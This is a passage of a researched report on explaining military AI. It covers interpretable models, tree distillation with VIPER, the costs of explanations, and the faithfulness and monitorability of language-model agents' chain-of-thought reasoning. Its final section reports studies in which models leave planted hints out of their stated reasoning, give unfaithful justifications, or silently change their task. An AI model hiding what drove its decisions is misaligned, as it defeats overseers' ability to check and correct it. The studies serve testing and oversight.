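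Her main example is a project to predict electrical failures and manhole fires in New York City. The records included repair notes typed by dispatchers and information on cables from the late nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made much larger gains by showing simple models to the power company's engineers, who spotted problems in the data. The most accurate models the team found were simple ones.

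Another example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate, from more than 130 factors, whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about equally accurate on data from one Florida county. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin believes that people could follow it if its owner published it. She also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine learning methods predicted new arrests no better than interpretable ones.

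The credit-risk competition that the scoring company FICO ran in 2018 is a fairer test. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model, in which each feature adds a separate amount to the score. The model won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes.

These examples come largely from Rudin's own projects, and none is military. They are most relevant to similar military tasks, such as predicting when an engine will fail, how long a convoy will take or whether a drone will finish its mission. For those tasks, a team that goes straight to a neural network is probably giving up interpretability without gaining performance.

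A simple model may perform better in use than in tests. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three. Each additional input to a drone is another sensor that can fail or be jammed by an enemy. But a drone with few inputs has fewer others to rely on when one is wrong, so simplicity helps only if the remaining inputs are reliable.

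Rudin accepts that complicated neural networks dominate computer vision and language, and says that these problems are not noisy, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. Military images can be noisy. A grey smudge four kilometres away may be a tank or a truck, and a thousand such smudges would include both. This noise does not make a simple model possible, however, because individual pixels still mean little. The same is true of raw radar and sonar data.

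In 2019, Rudin proposed a neural network for images that explains its decision by comparing parts of the picture with examples. During training, the network selects parts of training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay or, in a military version, the turret of a tank. It then classifies a new photograph by adding up how closely its parts resemble the prototypes. Because the network uses these comparisons to reach its decision, they are not a post hoc explanation. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, though harder to train.

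This result suggests that image models can be made partly interpretable with little loss of performance. But a person can follow only the last part of the process, because the earlier layers, which determine what counts as similar, are as opaque as those of any other network. A tester might see that the drone matched a farm trailer to a tank's turret and still not know whether the shape, the colour or the shadow caused the match.

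A military buyer can ask for a comparison on its own task without settling the general dispute. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. An army could write this into a contract, along with a requirement to test both models in conditions outside the training data. It would have to check that the supplier made a serious effort with the interpretable model, since a supplier that prefers to sell the black box could easily build a poor alternative.

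### Explaining the original model afterwards

A team can avoid losing accuracy by keeping its best model and adding a post hoc explanation, such as a heat map or a local surrogate. The drone's classifier labels every vehicle as it did before, because the explanation does not affect its decisions. However, the explanation may not accurately describe how the model makes them.

Rudin argues that explanations from a simple surrogate model "must be wrong" to some extent. If the surrogate matched the original model in every case, the team could discard the original and use the surrogate. Otherwise the team has two models to check for faults instead of one.

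A surrogate can even match every output and still misdescribe the calculation. In the criminal justice example, age and previous offences are correlated with race, so a surrogate that used race could imitate a model that never received it. The surrogate would then wrongly indicate that the model used race. Similarly, a surrogate for the drone might describe it as turning at ridges when it actually turns at the radars that stand on them.

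Rudin's argument holds for surrogates meant to replace the whole model, but not for every explanation, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. One example is the statement that the drone's boundary guard receives no data from the camera. The safest post hoc explanations are narrow claims of this kind, which a developer can check one by one.

### Copying a neural policy into a decision tree

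For a drone's policy, engineers can train a neural network and then replace it with a decision tree that imitates it. This is called distillation. Unlike a surrogate, the tree flies the drone, so it explains its own decisions exactly, and any difference from the network appears as a change in performance. A widely used method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe. It works as follows:

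1. Engineers train a neural network until it performs the task well. It will act as the teacher.
2. The teacher runs many simulated missions, and the software records each state *s*, the action the teacher chose, and its scores *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the available actions.
3. The software draws a training set from these records, favouring states in which a wrong action would be costly, and trains a decision tree to choose the teacher's actions.
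4. The tree runs the next missions. Its mistakes take it into states that the teacher would have avoided, and the software adds these states to the records with the action the teacher would have chosen there.
5. The software repeats steps 3 and 4 many times and keeps the tree that performs best.

In step 3, the chance of drawing a state is proportional to *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *V*(*s*) is the teacher's estimate of the reward from that state onwards. Policy summaries use nearly the same measure to pick out critical states. The software draws a state with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 forty times as often as one with scores of 0.51 and 0.49.

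Bastani and colleagues use an example to show why this weighting matters. A robot stands in a corridor, with the largest reward through a door near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The teacher walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always walks left agrees with the teacher at every step except one, but it misses the door and earns nothing, while a policy that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. A tree that copies 98% of a drone's actions could therefore be excellent or useless, depending on which 2% it gets wrong.

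They tested VIPER on four simulated tasks. The table gives each tree's size in nodes, counting both questions and final answers.

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Size of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong, a table-tennis video game | 21 | 21 | 769 nodes |
| A simplified version of Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 nodes |
| Cart-pole, balancing a pole on a moving cart | 200 | 200 | 3 nodes |
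| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 nodes |

The trees matched the networks on three tasks, where both reached the maximum reward, and earned about 4% less reward on the hardest, the running robot. That task is the most informative of the four, because a small difference between the models cannot show up when both score the maximum.

The best model in a set matters little if training cannot find it. In cart-pole, a method that trained decision trees directly, without a neural teacher, averaged only 104 out of 200 even after 200,000 practice runs, although a tree with one question and two answers can score 200. Bastani and colleagues build on earlier research suggesting that neural networks often perform better because they are easier to train, not because simpler models cannot represent a good solution.

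A decision tree can be too large to be interpretable. A reader can trace one decision of the running robot through its tree, although some decisions take at least 13 questions. But nobody can keep all 9,757 nodes in mind and foresee what the robot will do. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of VIPER, whose trees can grow so deep that people cannot work through them unaided.

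There is also a trade-off between a tree's size and its performance. On Atari Pong, where 0 means an even game, VIPER needed 31 nodes to score 0, 127 to score 20 and 769 to score 21. Going from 20 to 21 took six times as many nodes, and an army might accept slightly worse performance for a tree that its testers can read. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance, so better methods could reduce the loss in performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to tasks with several agents, such as a group of drones.

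A model can earn a good average reward and still fail in some situations, as the simplified version of Pong shows. The tree played perfectly in the researchers' tests, but verification software then found a starting position, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss. The original network did not have this fault, so the copying had introduced it. Because the policy was a small tree, the researchers could see the bad decision and add one rule to correct it. The software then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses from any of the permitted starting positions. The researchers could not tell whether the original network had other faults.

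Distillation can also preserve a teacher's faults. In a second version of cart-pole, the network and the tree both earned the maximum reward for keeping the pole up, but neither was stable, meaning that neither was sure to bring the pole back to rest after a disturbance. The researchers solved this by using a different teacher, a controller from conventional engineering with mathematical guarantees near the upright position. They copied it into another three-node tree and proved that the new tree was stable for small disturbances.

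All these trees worked from short lists of meaningful numbers. The neural teacher for Atari Pong took the screen image as input, but the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle after other software had extracted them. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent interpretable methods for video games often use a neural network for the extraction.

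A drone built in this way would have a decision tree with rules such as "turn east if there is a radar within 12 kilometres", and a separate neural network that detects radars. Testers could read the tree and perhaps prove that it keeps the drone away from every radar on its list. They would still need to test the detector in new terrain, because the tree will follow its rules even if the detector reports a radar that does not exist.

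## What explaining costs in time, attention and secrecy

Explanations take time and attention. A drone that flies by a readable decision tree may perform as well as one with an opaque neural network, yet its crew may do worse if they spend too long reading the tree. A convincing explanation can also lead people to accept a system's mistake. Explanations can give information to an enemy and use up battery and radio capacity.

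Most measurements of how explanations affect time, attention and judgement come from simulators, video games and online tasks, with students or paid volunteers instead of military crews. For military systems, the loss of secrecy and the extra power and bandwidth needed are inferred from civilian research and arithmetic.

### When a good decision comes too late

In the earlier example of 100 recommendations, a calibrating explanation raised the operator's good outcomes from 84 to 92, but the operator had unlimited time. Suppose instead that reading the explanation makes a share *q* of decisions late, and that a late decision counts as a failure. The success rate is then 0.92(1 − *q*). If 10% of decisions are late, it is 82.8%, which is worse than the 84% without an explanation. The break-even point is *q* = 1 − 84/92, or about 8.7%.

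The average delay is a poor guide to how many decisions will miss the deadline. Suppose an operator's decision times without explanations are normally distributed, with a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 3 seconds, and the deadline is 15 seconds. About 5% of decisions are late, so the success rate is 80%. If an explanation adds one second to every decision, 9% are late, but better judgement still raises the success rate to 84%. If it adds two seconds, 16% are late and the success rate falls to 77%. With a deadline of 25 seconds, the same two seconds would make almost no decisions late.

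The harm from a late decision also depends on what the system does when nobody answers. In the table, late recommendations are assumed to be right 80% of the time, the same as the others.

| If the operator is too late | Success rate with 10% late | Break-even share of late decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The case counts as a failure | 82.8% | 8.7% |
| The system drops the recommendation | 84.8% | 11.1% |
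| The system carries out the recommendation | 90.8% | 66.7% |

A designer could therefore avoid most of the harm from delay by letting the system act on its own, as Patriot does in automatic mode. But the system would then carry out about two wrong recommendations in every 100 without anyone having decided on them.

Delay has a different effect when recommendations arrive faster than the operator can handle them. An operator who spends 10 seconds on each can handle 360 an hour and, at 84% accuracy, gets 302 right. If explanations raise accuracy to 92% but lengthen each decision to 12 seconds, the operator handles 300 and gets 276 right. With that gain in accuracy, explanations increase the number of right decisions only if they lengthen each one by less than 9.5%. Even at 12 seconds, though, they reduce the number of wrong decisions from 58 to 24 an hour, and a commander approving targets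 should care more about this than about the number processed.

Explanations can speed up decisions. In the Australian experiments with automated advice, students decided about a second faster with the fuller display. The effect on speed seems to depend on the task, the display and the person.

### An explanation that helped novices and slowed experts

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used the building game Minecraft for two experiments on different ways for a machine teammate to explain itself. People only watched the machine in the first experiment and worked alongside it in the second. The US Air Force supported the research.

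In the first experiment, 48 people watched a player and a software-controlled robot at work. Every two minutes the screen went blank and they answered questions about what was happening. They watched one episode without explanations, one with a short phrase giving the robot's current action, such as "Chop Birch Wood", and one with the decision tree the robot was using. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand the robot's decisions, but only the tree reliably helped them predict the robot's behaviour.

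In the second experiment, 30 people played the game themselves. Each built a four-level house of 89 parts with the robot's help, once with each display. The robot could collect materials and make some of the parts, but only the person could build. Paleja and colleagues measured how long the team took to finish.

Seventeen participants counted as experts and 13 as novices, based on how fast each had built the house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display showed how the robot guessed what the person was doing as well as how it chose its own actions.

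Low fidelity cannot have caused this, because the trees on the screen were the robot's policy. The trees were also small, with at most two questions before an answer. A larger tree would probably have taken longer to read. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested 1,000 people in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* and found that they worked out a model's output less accurately as the number of steps increased.

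Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful robot would do, so they gained little from the display and lost time looking at it. This is plausible, but the groups were small and the researchers formed them after noticing two clusters in the building times. Experts might also gain more from explanations if the robot behaved in surprising ways.

Participants nevertheless rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, although all the robots ran the same program. They reported no significant difference in workload. An army that chose a display by asking its crews which they liked could therefore choose one that slows its best operators.

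### When more information leads to worse decisions

The convoy experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory show that adding a detail to an explanation can undo its benefit. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the full results. Sixty people recruited through a Florida university supervised a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. While watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages, they had to accept or reject route changes that software called RoboLeader suggested.

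RoboLeader made 18 suggestions to each person, six of them wrong. One group saw only the suggestions. A second group also saw the reason for each suggestion, and a third saw both the reason and how old the information behind it was (for example, one, four or six hours).

| Display | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | Right decisions, of 18 | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 14.1 | 7.6 seconds |
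| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 15.7 | 7.5 seconds |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 14.7 | 8.1 seconds |

Giving the reason reduced the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted by about two thirds. Adding the age of the information more than doubled the number from that lower level. Decision times did not differ significantly, so the extra detail appears to have harmed people's judgement without slowing them much.

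Wright and colleagues think the age of the information made the situation ambiguous. In a related analysis of eye movements, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), they conclude that people with the fullest display were probably overwhelmed and those who saw only the suggestions were probably complacent. The extra detail did not overwhelm everyone, since six of the 12 people who made all 18 decisions correctly had the fullest display.

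This finding is awkward because commanders sometimes need to know how old information is. A date on the database entry for the school in Minab might have led someone to check it. But age alone does not show whether a report is too old to use. A road may be clear an hour after a report of an ambush, while a six-hour-old report of a destroyed bridge is probably still accurate. A display could instead state what the age implies, such as "report may be out of date, confirm before rerouting." Someone would have to test whether that works better.

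Trust ratings would again have been misleading. People who saw the suggestion and the reason for it accepted the fewest wrong suggestions but gave the lowest average trust rating, 54.4 out of 84. The average was 58.6 for people who saw only the suggestion and 61.6 for those who also saw the age of the information.

In a second experiment, 60 other people also received information about the alternative route, and RoboLeader's explanations were longer. On average, people accepted 1.0 of the six wrong suggestions without reasons, 0.9 with reasons, and 1.5 when they also saw the age of the information. These differences were not significant, and people got about 13 of 18 decisions right with every display. Decisions took 10.9 seconds on average without reasons and 12.5 seconds with them. This overall difference fell just short of significance, but people took significantly longer to accept correct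 suggestions when they had reasons to read.

If the difference is real, the reasons lengthened each decision by about 15% without any measurable benefit. That delay would exceed the 9.5% limit in the worked example even if the reasons had improved accuracy. But the simulation paused while participants decided, so the experiment could not show whether the delay would cause failures.

These results should not outweigh all the earlier evidence. DST Group, Australia's defence science agency, reviewed the early experiments and found that showing an agent's reasoning was generally beneficial. But a designer can't assume that a benefit from giving one reason will continue as more information is added to the display.

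### Understanding a model but missing its mistakes

An explanation can also fail by making wrong advice more convincing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with about 100 online workers in each condition. In one task, workers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. They earned a bonus if they judged more than 90% of the reviews correctly, which they could not do just by following the AI.

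People were right 82% of the time when working alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. When the software also highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, they were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different from 89%. Explanations did not improve accuracy on book reviews or law school admission test questions either.

The averages don't show that explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Better explanations did not solve the problem, since those one of the researchers wrote for the reviews were no more effective than the software's. The explanations had much the same effect as the persuasive explanation in the example of 100 recommendations.

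People can understand a model well and still fail to correct it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Most of them saw a model's prediction for each apartment. The model used either two or eight features, and the researchers either showed or hid how much each one added to the price. The groups being compared saw the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

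People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But when they made their own estimates for ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see this rule corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

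Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the visible numbers distracted people from the odd layout, and that people who could predict the model's price used it as a starting point for their own. Predictability is therefore not enough to keep a drone crew from relying too much on the drone. The crew may know exactly when the drone will label a vehicle a tank and still not notice that the vehicle is a farm truck.

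### Results from hundreds of experiments

Single experiments can mislead, so an average across many is useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures each difference in performance with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

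People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference. The experiments varied so much that explanations could still have helped in some and hurt in others.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI again 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to overrule the AI.

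An explanation is therefore most promising when the operator knows something the system does not, as in Mercado's experiment with outside intelligence. If the operator has no such knowledge and is worse at the task than the system, encouraging them to reconsider each recommendation may reduce accuracy. An armed force may still want a person to decide for legal or ethical reasons, but it should measure any resulting loss of accuracy.

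The newest figures are more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). But this time, improvements over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations (*p* = 0.002).

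This does not show that the explanations caused the improvement. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in their tasks, participants or AI systems. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks. And the result compares the team with a person alone, but an army that has already decided to buy an aid needs to know whether the aid works better with or without explanations. Experiments that randomly assign people to the two versions are better evidence of this.

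### Ways to reduce the harm

One solution is to give short explanations during the mission and save longer ones for training and debriefing. The novices in the Minecraft experiment did best with a short phrase, while people who only watched learned more from the full tree. A crew could study the tree before flying, see only "heading east, avoiding radar" in the air, and review the turn after landing, when there is no deadline. It is reasonable to expect a debrief to improve decisions on the next mission, but none of these experiments tested this.

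A crew should also be able to reduce the display as it gains experience. The setting should depend on experience of the conditions as well as total flying hours, because a crew that knows the drone well in one valley may be a novice in snow.

Asking people to judge before they see the advice may protect them from a persuasive explanation. In a third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people estimate every price before they saw the model. Showing the model's workings then did not make people worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers also changed other parts of the procedure, so the order may not be the only reason. Judging twice also takes time, and while reviewers who check targets days ahead may have that time, a Patriot crew does not.

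A warning about unusual cases takes less time. In a fourth experiment, some people saw a note that an apartment's layout was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared. A drone's software could similarly flag a photograph that looks unlike its training images. This would help only if the software recognised the photograph as unusual and raised few enough false alarms that the crew kept reading the warnings.

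Bansal and colleagues tried varying the explanation with the AI's confidence. The software explained only the AI's preferred answer when the AI was confident, and added the argument for the alternative when it was less confident. In both sets of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes fell in the less confident half, so the software gave both sides in most of the cases where this could help. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

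Explanations on demand are not a solution either, since they did not make the students in the Australian experiments more accurate.

Dividing the work between the person and the machine may help more than explaining every recommendation. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams compared more favourably with the better of the two working alone when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is also exploratory. In military analysis, software might find vehicles in thousands of photographs while a person checks whether each site is still in military use. The person would then focus on a question the software cannot answer well, instead of reading why it labelled a vehicle a tank.

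An army that tests these designs with its own crews should keep the real deadlines. When a crew answers too late, the testers should record what the system would have done and score that result. If they pause the clock while the crew reads, they will overestimate the value of the explanation.

### What an enemy can learn from an explanation

An explanation that helps an operator predict a drone can also help an enemy predict it. Researchers have studied a related problem in commercial AI, where a company wants to explain its model's decisions without revealing the model itself.

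*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies explanations based on gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. In the simplest case, the model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals the whole model. An outsider who saw only the model's outputs would need about as many outputs as the model has inputs to work out the weights.

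Neural networks are harder to reconstruct, but explanations help an outsider copy them too. For one simple type of network, Milli and colleagues proved that the number of explanations an outsider needs does not grow with the number of inputs. In tests on two standard sets of small images, copying a model took orders of magnitude fewer queries with explanations than without. Other forms of explanation carry similar risks. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) examines how counterfactuals can help an outsider copy a model, and cites research on what heat maps can reveal about image classifiers.

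In these studies, the outsider can choose inputs and receive an explanation for each one. A bank's customers may be able to do this through a website, but an enemy watching a drone usually can't. The closest military equivalents would be an exported system, a supplier's test service with weak security, or a captured drone with working software. Any estimate of how much an enemy could learn in these cases is inferred from the civilian work, not measured.

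An enemy that captures a drone may obtain its network without having to reconstruct it. The enemy would still have to work out why the drone turns, and a stored explanation would save some of that work. But an army should not rely on the network's opacity for protection, because the enemy can apply the same published explanation methods to the captured copy.

If a drone comes down behind enemy lines, its logs could reveal more than its model does. A record that the drone turned because a radar signal exceeded a certain strength gives away part of its tactics. The flight data may also show where it took off, what it was looking for and the range of its sensors. The detailed records that investigators want are therefore a security risk.

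An army can reduce this risk without giving up the investigation. The drone can save its inputs, its software version and any random numbers it drew instead of storing explanations, which investigators can produce later from these records. It can encrypt the records with one key while the key needed to decrypt them stays at the base. Erasing the records when the drone crashes would reduce the risk further, but it would destroy the evidence when investigators are most likely to need it.

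The explanations that are most useful to a commander may also be the most sensitive. Knowing that the drone fails in snow or abandons a road at a faint radar signal helps the commander plan, but it would also help the enemy. If access is restricted, however, an allied unit or a junior operator may not receive the warning. A sensible compromise would be to give each crew the limits that matter for its mission, such as "do not use in snow", and keep the detailed thresholds with the developers and testers.

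Secrecy may protect a drone only temporarily, since an enemy can learn its habits by watching it fly. A leaked explanation also becomes outdated. If the developers retrain the drone's policy every two weeks, an explanation of last month's version may mislead the enemy as much as it would the crew.

### Computing and sending explanations

The computing an explanation needs depends mostly on how many times the method runs the model. A decision tree needs almost no extra computing, because the system has already followed the branch that explains its decision. A gradient heat map needs roughly one extra pass through the network, in reverse. LIME, which tests many altered copies of a photograph, may need a thousand runs.

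Suppose a drone's network takes 0.03 seconds to classify a photograph. Running LIME with 1,000 copies of the photograph then takes 30 seconds, which is too slow for an operator with a 15-second deadline. If the computer draws an extra 15 watts, one explanation uses 450 joules, enough to keep a 150-watt drone in the air for three seconds. A hundred explanations would take 50 minutes and shorten the flight by five minutes. These figures are invented, but they show why a small drone might explain a few important photographs and leave the rest for a computer on the ground.

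Exact Shapley values can take far more computing time. Dividing a score among three parts of an image requires testing only eight combinations of covered and visible parts. With 50 patches there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take this drone's computer a million years to test. Analysts therefore estimate the values from a sample of combinations, which still requires many runs of the model.

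The drone also has to send the explanation. On a slow radio link of 9,600 bits per second, a 50-character message takes about 0.04 seconds. An uncompressed heat map of 640 by 512 points, with one byte for each, takes about four and a half minutes. With Grad-CAM, the drone can send the coarse map, a grid of 20 by 16 points, in about a quarter of a second and let the ground station enlarge it.

Even a short message could help an enemy locate a drone that would otherwise keep its radio silent. When jamming cuts the link, as it can for the Russian V2U, no explanation can reach the operator. The drone then has to save what it can for the debrief, and the crew have to rely on what they learned before take-off.

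## Language-model agents that state their own reasoning

Some AI systems write out their reasons in ordinary words before they answer, so staff can read an explanation without using a separate method to produce one. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. An agent is such a model plus software that lets it search databases, run other programs, keep notes and work through a task in many steps.

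Suppose a brigade's planning agent has to recommend sending either a reconnaissance drone or a foot patrol to check a road tomorrow. The agent's language model uses all the text it has received to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. If the model writes "the patrol needs five hours", it can use that figure in every later step.

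The text is therefore part of the computation, unlike a heat map or a local surrogate, which does not affect the decision it explains. Deleting the line about five hours could change the recommendation.

However, the text need not contain everything that led to the recommendation. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, a 2026 paper, models the process with a prompt *X*, a reasoning text *Z* and an output *O*. The prompt influences the reasoning, and both influence the output:

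P(*O* | *X*) = Σ P(*Z* | *X*) P(*O* | *X*, *Z*), summed over all possible reasoning texts *Z*.

Because *X* also appears in the last term, something in the prompt can affect the output without appearing in *Z*. If the prompt includes a message in which the operations officer favours the drone, the agent may recommend the drone for that reason but write only about the wind. The reader also sees none of the vast amount of arithmetic the network does to produce each token.

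The paper uses the conditional mutual information *I*(*Z*; *O* | *X*) to measure how much the reasoning reveals about the output to someone who already has the prompt. If this value is zero, reading the reasoning does not help that person predict what the agent will do.

An army also has to check whether its supplier provides the model's original reasoning or only a summary. Developers have reasons to withhold the original, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. A summary is a post hoc explanation and may leave out the sentence the staff need.

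### Agents in planning and command staffs

Armed forces are adopting these agents mainly for command and control (planning operations and directing forces). In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that the announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The language model in Maven that drafts legal justifications for strikes also does staff work.

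Richard and colleagues describe five invented scenarios for language-model agents. In one, a planning agent gives questions about supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents and combines their answers into a plan. In another, an agent tracks the condition of all units in a theatre and keeps proposing new tasks for them.

Like Maven, these agents advise people and do not attack targets themselves. The image network in an autonomous weapon usually produces no written reasoning, so research on stated reasoning reveals little about it. But the options an agent suggests can include strikes, so here too there is a risk that people will approve them hastily.

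There is little evidence on how stated reasons affect military staffs. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) describes a simulated planning cell in which an AI agent gave its rationale and confidence while helping to judge whether a cyber attack was proportionate. The researchers also simulated the human planner and chose the starting values for trust, workload and the quality of explanations. The results follow from those assumptions and don't show how real planners would respond.

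### Testing whether the text mentions a hint

Researchers often test the fidelity of stated reasoning, which they call faithfulness, by planting a hint:

1. They give the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert prefers it.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer changes to match the hint.
4. They count how many of the reasoning texts in those cases mention the hint's influence.

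Suppose a tester gives the planning agent 200 problems and adds a note that the operations officer prefers the drone. The recommendation changes from patrol to drone in 50 cases, and the stated reasoning includes the officer's preference in 20 of them, for a score of 40%. In the other 30, the reasoning includes factors such as light wind and a full battery but not the note.

Some of the 50 changes may be due to chance, because an agent can give different answers to the same question. If the agent also switched to the drone in 20 of the 200 problems when the tester reran them without the note, the note may have caused only about 30 of the changes. The tester therefore needs these reruns as a control.

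Early results varied widely. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported lower figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The two results for DeepSeek-R1 differ by 20 percentage points, so a score depends on the test as well as the model.

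Anthropic's study also found that the unfaithful texts were longer on average than the faithful ones. A staff officer could therefore be wrong to take a long, detailed rationale as a sign of candour.

These models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. A model's training and family predicted this rate better than its size did.

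The type of hint also mattered. Models mentioned a hint that appealed to consistency in only 35.5% of cases, and a hint that appealed to a user's stated opinion in 53.9%. The second figure is a concern for a headquarters, where staff often know a senior officer's preference before they start planning.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, an officer who receives only the answer is much less likely to learn about the influence.

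The percentages are less exact than they look, because they depend on whether a vague sentence counts as mentioning the hint. Young reports that three automated grading methods gave overall scores up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

### Other ways the text can mislead

A hint test covers only influences that the tester thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without any planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions but reasons differently each time. A planning agent might say yes when asked whether the northern road is safer than the southern one, and yes again when asked the reverse. A military tester can easily run this check because it does not require knowing the right answer.

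*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways stated reasoning can be unfaithful and notes that no single test detects all three.

| How the text misleads | Test |
|---|---|
| It justifies an answer that the model had already settled on | Plant a hint and see whether the text mentions it |
| Writing it helps the model compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Shorten or alter the text and see whether the answer changes as expected |
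| Its exact wording carries information that a reader cannot see | Reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and see whether performance falls |

The second test can give an ambiguous result. Suppose a tester changes "wind 12 knots" to "wind 40 knots" in the planning agent's reasoning, and the agent still recommends the drone. The agent may have ignored its own reasoning, or it may have used the correct wind speed from the prompt. The tester has to change the figure in both places to tell which.

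A model can also reason sensibly about the wrong task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source documents. On one set of sources, a Claude Sonnet model argued in 65.1% of its reasoning texts that the source was misinformation, and then produced an unfaithful output. The reasoning looked responsible, and only a reader with the original instruction could tell that the model had changed the task.

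If an intelligence officer asks an agent for an exact summary of an enemy broadcast, the agent might correct the broadcast's false claims and give sensible reasons for doing so. The commander would then receive an inaccurate account of what the enemy had told its own troops. A reasoning record should therefore always include the instruction, so that readers can check whether the agent followed it.

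### Monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor, either a person or a second AI model, can tell from a model's stated reasoning what the model has done or will do. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness. If the planning agent writes "no pictures of this road exist, so I will mark it as checked anyway", a monitor can stop the plan even if the text omits other influences on the decision.

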